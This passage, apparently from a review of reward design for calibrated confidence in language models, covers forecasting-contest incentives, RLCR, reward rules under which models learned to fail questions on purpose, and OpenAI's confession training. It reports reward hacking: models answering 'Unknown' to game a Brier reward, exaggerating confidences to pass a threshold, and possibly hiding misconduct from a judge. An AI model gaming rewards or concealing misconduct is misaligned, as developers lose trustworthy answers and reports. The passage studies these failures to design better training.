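The disadvantage is that skill raises a forecaster's chance of winning very little. Even a forecaster who knew for certain whether the storm was coming would win only 12.4 percent of the time on average. Witkowski and colleagues also proposed holding a separate lottery for each event and giving the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. With enough events, this almost always picks the best forecaster. But it keeps forecasters honest only if learning one outcome wouldn't change their estimates for the others, which rules out five ports in the path of the same storm.

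### Scores that depend on when a question closes

Platforms can also distort forecasts without offering a prize. Sempere and Lawsen examined the scoring rule that Good Judgment Open and several related platforms used in 2021. Forecasters could update their estimates daily, and the platforms averaged their Brier scores over the days until the question closed. If the event happened early, the question closed early, and the average over those few days counted as much as an average over a whole year would have.

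Suppose an event has a 10 percent chance of happening in two weeks' time and otherwise can't happen at all, but the question stays open for a year. The forecast for the first two weeks has a weight of 1 if the event happens and 2/52 if it doesn't. Its best value is therefore

0.1/(0.1 + 0.9 × 2/52) ≈ 0.74.

A forecaster who believes 10 percent should report 74 percent. As with erasure that becomes more likely in a storm, the outcome affects how much each score counts. The platform can fix this by weighting each day by its share of the question's planned length, regardless of when the question closes. Good Judgment told Sempere and Lawsen that it already knew about the problem and that the private platform for its best forecasters used a proper rule.

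Letting forecasters choose their questions also causes problems. If a platform ranks people by their average Brier score, someone with an average of 0.16 should skip every question whose probability is between 0.2 and 0.8, even if she knows the exact probability. Adding up scores relative to the crowd removes this problem but rewards people for copying the crowd's estimate on questions they know nothing about. Relative scores also discourage forecasters from sharing what they know. The organizers of a tournament on AI progress with $50,000 in prizes had to require comments from participants after the first round.

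### What carries over to AI

An AI that maximizes its average reward has no reason to hedge, so it would ignore the ticket and needs neither random payment nor the binarized rule. The Pittsburgh results also depend on how people read a table of chances. A model trained directly on its scores doesn't have to read such a table, but a model that only sees the rule in its instructions might make similar mistakes.

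But the developer can reintroduce the problem through how it uses the scores. Suppose a model has to pass a test with three independent yes-or-no questions, each with a 0.6 probability of yes. It scores 1 − (q − u)² on each and needs a total of 2.6 to pass. Honest reports total at most 2.52, so an honest model always fails. If the model instead reports 1, 1 and 0.6, it passes whenever the first two answers are yes, which happens 36 percent of the time. Each question's score is still proper and depends on only one report, but the model is now rewarded for passing rather than for its total score.

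Choosing the best of several models works like a tournament. A developer who trains ten versions and keeps the one with the highest score on a short test may select one that exaggerates and got lucky, even if none was trained to beat the others. A longer test helps if the outcomes are independent, but a hundred questions about the same storm are little better than one. Training methods that rescale each reward using the rewards of other answers can also change the incentives.

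## Training experiments with language models

The theorems describe the output that earns the most reward, but training may not find it. Most of the experiments below used GRPO (group relative policy optimization) or a close variant, in which the model writes several outputs for the same question and a program scores each one. Training then makes the outputs that score above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. A model can therefore learn to report honest numbers only if some of its outputs already contain them and score better than the rest.

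### One answer and one confidence

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so the model often had good reason to be unsure. They compared RLCR, which rewards correctness minus the Brier score, with ordinary training that rewards only correctness. They also trained a second model as a classifier to estimate whether the first model's answers were right.

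| Method | Accuracy, HotpotQA | ECE, HotpotQA | Accuracy, unfamiliar tasks | ECE, unfamiliar tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness only, plus classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

RLCR barely reduced accuracy and calibrated the model slightly better than the classifier did, without a second model. On unfamiliar tasks, rewarding only correctness made calibration worse than before training. RLCR improved calibration, though the error remained large.

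A model can have a low ECE even if its confidences aren't very informative. A model that wrote 0.62 beside every HotpotQA answer would be almost perfectly calibrated, with a Brier score of about 0.235. RLCR's Brier score was 0.21, compared with 0.37 for correctness-only training, so most of the improvement could have come from learning how often the model is right overall. But the RLCR model also learned, partly, to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Given a random right answer and a random wrong one, it was more confident in the right one about 69 percent of the time, while the correctness-only model did no better than chance.

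On mathematics, RLCR reduced ECE from 0.26 to 0.10, while accuracy barely changed, from 72.9 to 72.7 percent. The classifier also reached 0.10 and was better at telling right answers from wrong ones. In another version, the model first learned to imitate 500 written examples of reasoning about uncertainty. This reduced ECE to 0.08 on mathematics and from 0.25 to 0.18 on unfamiliar tasks, but accuracy on those tasks fell from 50.9 to 43.8 percent. Damani and colleagues suspect that the imitation stage made the model lose some of what it had learned before.

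RLCR also asks the model to write an analysis of its uncertainty before stating a confidence. Without the analysis, ECE on HotpotQA rose from 0.03 to 0.09. Giving the same instructions to the correctness-only model reduced its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34, so the reward mattered much more than the instructions.

Damani and colleagues also checked whether the RLCR model's confidences in rival answers were coherent. They asked it each question repeatedly, averaged its confidence in each distinct answer and added up the averages. On HotpotQA the sums were close to 1. On unfamiliar tasks they were often above 1, which is incoherent when only one answer can be right, though the correctness-only model's sums were further from 1.

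### Models that learned to fail on purpose

Tan and colleagues tested whether models exploit rewards that favor deliberate mistakes. They trained three small models on up to four sets of questions, two based on HotpotQA and two on mathematics. The table shows the accuracy of Qwen2.5-3B. The three rewards listed directly below "correctness only" are hackable in theory, and the last two are safe.

| Reward | BigMath, hard | DeepMath, easy | HotpotQA-Modified, easy | HotpotQA-Modified, medium | HotpotQA-Modified, hard |
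|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 32.3% | 53.1% | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Brier score alone | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Correctness plus logarithmic score | 27.5% | 0.0% | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
| Correctness minus twice the Brier score | 31.9% | 0.0% | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| RLCR | 31.2% | 51.1% | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Quizzes with equal weights | 31.7% | 33.1% | 61.1% | 40.0% | 19.2% |

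When the Brier score was the only reward, the model failed nearly every question, in some cases by answering "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. With twice the Brier score, the result depended on the questions. On HotpotQA-Modified, accuracy fell by about a sixth on easy questions and by more than half on hard ones, as we would expect from a model that fails on purpose when it is unsure. The logarithmic score reduced accuracy more, since it makes deliberate mistakes advantageous over a wider range of probabilities.

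The theory predicts when deliberate mistakes are rewarded better than it predicts whether a model will learn to make them. Under twice the Brier score, a deliberate mistake raises the expected reward whenever the model's chance of being right is below one half. Yet the model gave up even on easy DeepMath questions, which it could get right 53 percent of the time, and kept trying on hard BigMath questions, which it got right only a third of the time. Tan and colleagues leave open when a model will discover the exploit. They saw no sign of it under the logarithmic score with a weight of 0.19, where a deliberate mistake raises the expected reward only if the model's answer would almost certainly be wrong anyway.

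Most of the safe rewards kept accuracy within about four percentage points of correctness-only training. The exception was the reward built from equally weighted quizzes, under which accuracy was 20 points lower on easy DeepMath questions. That reward gives the model no incentive to fail, so the training process probably caused the drop.

### Three answers with three confidences

Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, trained Qwen3-8B to give three different answers in one output, each with its own confidence. Let uᵢ be 1 if answer i is right and 0 otherwise, and let qᵢ be the confidence stated for it. The reward is

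u₁ + u₂ + u₃ − [(q₁ − u₁)² + (q₂ − u₂)² + (q₃ − u₃)²]/3.

This is a separable rule. Each answer and its confidence q earn u − (q − u)²/3, where u is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The score is therefore correctness minus a Brier score with a weight of 1/3. At a confidence of 0, a right answer earns 2/3 and a wrong one earns 0, so a deliberate mistake doesn't raise the score in any slot.

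A ship might reach Rotterdam, Antwerp or Hamburg first, with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Naming all three ports with honest confidences gives an average reward of 0.82, and replacing Hamburg with Madrid at a confidence of 0 lowers this to 0.75. The drawback of dividing the Brier scores by three is that misstating one confidence by 0.1 lowers the average reward by only 0.0033.

The experiments used patient descriptions, each with a set of plausible diagnoses, HotpotQA questions with paragraphs missing, and programming tasks. They compared models trained with this reward to give three answers against models trained the same way without the calibration term, and against RLCR models that gave a single answer. The table shows expected calibration error (ECE).

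| Training | Answers measured | Medical | Trivia | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three answers, correctness only | All three | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.51 |
| Three answers with calibration term | All three | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.33 |
| Three answers, correctness only | Top answer | 0.16 | 0.38 | 0.54 |
| Three answers with calibration term | Top answer | 0.01 | 0.31 | 0.37 |
| RLCR, one answer | Top answer | 0.02 | 0.13 | 0.53 |

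The medical confidences were well calibrated, but they may carry little information about individual patients. The model's first diagnosis was right 43 percent of the time. On average, 0.77 of its three diagnoses were right, so the second and third were right an average of about 17 percent of the time. Using the same confidences of 0.43, 0.17 and 0.17 for every patient would have given an average Brier score of about 0.18, the same as the trained model's.

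Training on three answers also changed which answers the model gave. The single-answer RLCR model got 55 percent of its top diagnoses right, compared with 43 percent for the three-answer model. But three separate samples from the single-answer model contained fewer right diagnoses in total, an average of 0.65 against the three-answer model's 0.77, and used nearly three times as much text. The summed reward gives the same credit for a right answer in any position, which may explain why the three-answer model's first answer was right less often.

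### Confidences that add up to one

On trivia, the three-answer model's top confidence was much less accurate than the single-answer model's. Each question had one right answer, and fewer than 30 percent of the model's sets of three contained it. Accurate confidences would therefore usually add up to much less than 1, but Puri and colleagues found that the model's confidences strongly tended to add up to 1. In a medical example, the model gave tuberculosis 0.40, pneumonia 0.30 and bronchitis 0.30.

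This habit lowered the model's reward. Suppose the three answers have probabilities of 0.15, 0.08 and 0.04, but the model writes 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Its average reward is then about 0.12, while honest confidences would get about 0.19. Reporting honest confidences was still the best strategy, but the model didn't learn it in training.

GRPO can only reinforce outputs that the model writes, so if the confidences add up to 1 in every output for a question, it can't reinforce one with a lower total. Puri and colleagues say that exploration could in principle overcome this habit, but found that it didn't in practice.

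But the three confidences can't always have summed to 1. Comparing their sum with how often one of the answers was right gave an ECE of 0.44, and this error would have been above 0.70 if the sum had always been 1.

A separate formatting reward may also have contributed. For questions with one right answer, it required the confidences to add up to no more than 1. Honest probabilities always meet this requirement, so it leaves the best output unchanged. But a model whose three confidences already add up to 1 can't raise one without lowering another. Puri and colleagues don't report a run without this cap.

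A simple remedy is to add an option for the remaining probability. Wang, Ma and Liu (2025), in *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt*, asked models for a probability distribution over all the answers they could think of, plus "None of the above". In the trivia example, the honest report would then be 0.15, 0.08, 0.04 and 0.73, which add up to 1. During training, an output whose probabilities didn't add up to 1 scored −1, the same as a wrong answer stated with complete confidence.

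The table shows ECE on open-ended questions after training with three ways of asking for confidence.

| Model | One answer | Two guesses | Distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.09 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.23 | 0.14 | 0.08 |

Accuracy was similar for all three. On multiple-choice questions, asking for a distribution also gave the lowest ECE, but the values were higher, at 0.15 to 0.29.

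Wang and colleagues tested the effect of the "None of the above" option only by changing the instructions, without further training. Removing the option raised ECE on open-ended questions from 0.33 to 0.50 for Qwen3-4B and from 0.10 to 0.13 for the much stronger GPT-4.1. This suggests the option would reduce the tendency to make probabilities sum to one, but Puri and colleagues didn't include it in their three-answer training.

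Training a model to give a good distribution would also require scoring every number in it. Wang and colleagues say that their reward follows RLCR, which scores one answer and one confidence. If they scored only the most likely answer, the model had no direct incentive to divide the remaining probability truthfully. A model that believes Rotterdam has a 0.6 chance could give Antwerp 0.1 and Hamburg 0.3, whatever it believes about those two, without losing any reward.

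### A confidence for every sentence

A long answer makes many claims, and a reader may want to know which ones to check. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *LoVeC*, trained models to add a confidence from 0 to 10 to every sentence. Another language model compares each sentence with reference documents and gives it a factuality score between 0 and 1. Apart from some rescaling, the confidence reward is the average over all sentences of

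f ln c + (1 − f) ln(1 − c),

where f is the factuality of a sentence and c is its confidence, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. If the text is fixed, the best confidence for each sentence is its expected factuality.

But the model also writes the text, and some sentences can earn a higher reward than others. A sentence that is certain to be true or certain to be false can earn 0, the highest possible score. A sentence that is certain to be exactly half true earns at most −0.69, at the correct confidence of 0.5. Because the reward is an average, a model could also raise it by adding obvious statements.

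Zhang and colleagues therefore added smaller rewards for informative and correctly formatted text. They report that the answers maintained their length and accuracy and that they saw no signs of reward hacking. They also tested the models on fixed text, which a model can't change to improve its score. When Llama-3-8B wrote its own biographies, its calibration error fell from 24 percent before training to 11 percent after GRPO. On fixed text, the trained model's error was 4 percent.

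Their results also show why calibration error alone isn't enough. On questions like those used for training, the original model's error was only 6 percent, slightly lower than the 8 percent after GRPO on self-written text. But its confidences had a rank correlation of just 0.09 with factuality, compared with 0.63 after training.

A second training method used pairs of answers with identical sentences. One answer used the fact-checker's scores as its confidences, and the other used random incorrect confidences. Training taught the model to prefer the first. Because only the confidences differed, no pair could reward the model for choosing easier things to say. This method worked about as well as GRPO, with an error of 6 percent on biographies when the model wrote its own text.

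### Separate confidences for the reasoning and the answer

*RL-ARC* (Lee and Lee, 2026) asked for two confidences about a single answer, q for the answer itself and r for the reasoning behind it. Nobody checks the reasoning during training, so r has no outcome of its own to be scored against. RL-ARC starts from the RLCR reward for the answer and q, then subtracts a multiple of (q − r)² if the answer is right or a multiple of r² if it is wrong.

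The first of these penalties combines two reports, so the reward isn't separable, and honesty is no longer the best strategy. If both penalties have a weight of 1 and the answer has probability p of being right, the best q is p/(1 + p(1 − p)) and the best r is p times that. The table gives the best reports for p = 0.6, along with the ECE that Lee and Lee measured on unfamiliar tasks when they trained Qwen2.5-7B with different combinations of penalties. (Their weights need not have been 1.)

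| Penalties added to RLCR | Best q | Best r | Measured ECE of q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.60 | Any | 0.20 |
| Right answers only | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.21 |
| Wrong answers only | 0.60 | 0 | 0.15 |
| Both | 0.48 | 0.29 | 0.16 |

The full method gives the model an incentive to understate its confidence, yet it produced better calibration than RLCR. Models are often overconfident on unfamiliar tasks, so an incentive to report lower confidence can improve their calibration. An improvement in measured calibration therefore doesn't show that a reward makes honesty optimal.

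Accuracy on unfamiliar tasks was also slightly higher under RL-ARC than under RLCR (47.3 percent versus 46.0 percent). Lee and Lee report that r became better calibrated too, but they used a language model to judge whether the reasoning was correct, and they warn that this judge can make mistakes. The reward does not ensure that r scores best when it equals the true probability that the reasoning is sound.

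### Confessions

A self-report can be text instead of a number. In *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (2025), researchers at OpenAI trained GPT-5 Thinking to write a "confession" on request after its main answer, reporting whether it had followed its instructions. The reward for the confession depends only on its honesty and doesn't affect the reward for the main answer, so a model that cheated on a task can admit it without losing the reward it got by cheating.

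This resembles a separable rule because each part of the output has its own reward. But a confession has no simple outcome, such as rain or no rain, to score it against. A judge has to decide whether it is honest, and a model that could fool the judge might earn a higher reward by hiding its misconduct. The researchers assume that admitting misconduct is usually easier than covering it up convincingly. They found that the model often confessed when its main answer was deceptive or left out its shortcomings, and that training made its confessions modestly more honest.

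### How training can tie separate scores together

Training can link the terms of even a separable reward, because the same network produces all the estimates and is trained on the sum of those terms.

GRPO connects the estimates in an output because it uses their total reward to adjust every token, or short piece of text. Suppose one output has a wrong first answer and an honest second confidence, while another has a right first answer and an exaggerated second confidence. The second output probably gets more reward, so training reinforces its exaggeration as well. Over many comparisons such accidents should cancel out, but they can hide a weak signal about honesty. In the three-answer reward, a right answer gets at least 2/3 more than a wrong one with the same confidence. Misstating another confidence by 0.1 lowers the reward by only 0.0033 on average, which is about 200 times less.

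A developer can avoid this by training the confidence directly. *ConfTuner* (2025) applies a version of the Brier score to the probabilities a model gives to the possible confidence tokens. The loss is lowest when the model puts all its probability on the token closest to its true chance of being right. For several answers, a developer could compute this loss for each confidence and add up the results. None of the training runs described above compares a single total reward with separate rewards for each number, so we don't know how much of the trivia failure comes from using a single total.

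The second connection is through shared parameters. Training that changes how the network writes one number may also change how it writes another. The experiment with RL-ARC is the closest thing to a test. Its penalty for wrong answers contains r but not q and leaves the best q unchanged, yet adding it reduced the ECE of q from 0.20 to 0.15. A plausible explanation is that a model that learns to express less confidence in its reasoning also becomes less confident in its answers. The effect was helpful here, but it isn't guaranteed to be helpful in other cases. This is only one comparison, and Lee and Lee didn't design it to test the effect of shared parameters.

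The third connection is that a language model writes its output in order, so each number can influence later ones. If the model writes a high confidence for the first sentence, it might write high confidences for the rest. Zhang and colleagues checked for this in their sentence-by-sentence method and report that the confidences depended on the current statement, not on earlier confidences. With the sum-to-one habit, the numbers do seem to depend on one another, since the last confidence has to bring the total to one.

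A different architecture can rule out this influence. *Narrow Decision Models* (Antunes, Schmith and colleagues, 2026) describes a small model, built at the software company Softplan, that answers several questions about a document at once. A mask lets the part of the network working on each question read the document but not the other questions. In tests, asking a question alone or together with others gave the same answer up to rounding error, and removing the mask changed the results substantially. The model outputs probabilities directly instead of writing text, so the method doesn't carry over easily to an AI that explains its estimates in prose. The questions also still share parameters.

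The fourth connection comes from rescaling the rewards. Standard GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each output's reward, then divides by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how much the rewards vary. This division can undo a proper scoring rule's incentive to report truthfully, even for a single estimate. Suppose the storm has a 0.7 probability and the model writes two outputs, reporting 0.6 and 0.8. Both are off by 0.1, so they should do equally well under f.

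| | Report 0.6 | Report 0.8 | Advantage of 0.8 | Advantage after dividing by the standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Storm | 0.84 | 0.96 | 0.12 | 2 |
| No storm | −0.36 | −0.64 | −0.28 | −2 |
| Average | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0 | 0.8 |

Before the division, the higher report gains a little when the storm comes and loses more when it doesn't, and the two effects cancel on average. The division makes all gains and losses the same size. Storms are more common than calm days, so the higher report now gains on average, and training pushes the model towards certainty.

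Michael Bereket and Jure Leskovec reported in *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) that GRPO makes models overconfident when outcomes are random. Wang and colleagues cite this paper when they leave out GRPO's division by the standard deviation of rewards within each group. Tan and colleagues leave it out too.

With several estimates, the division also lets the scores for one question change the weight of another. Suppose the firm asks about the storm and several other events, and the total scores of the model's outputs vary twice as much when the storm comes, mainly because of the other events. After the division, the storm estimate counts about half as much when the storm comes. The best report for a probability of 0.7 is then roughly

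(0.5 × 0.7)/(0.5 × 0.7 + 0.3) ≈ 0.54.

None of these experiments tests how dividing a summed reward affects several estimates at once. Leaving out the division avoids the problem, because subtracting the average shifts every output's reward by the same amount.
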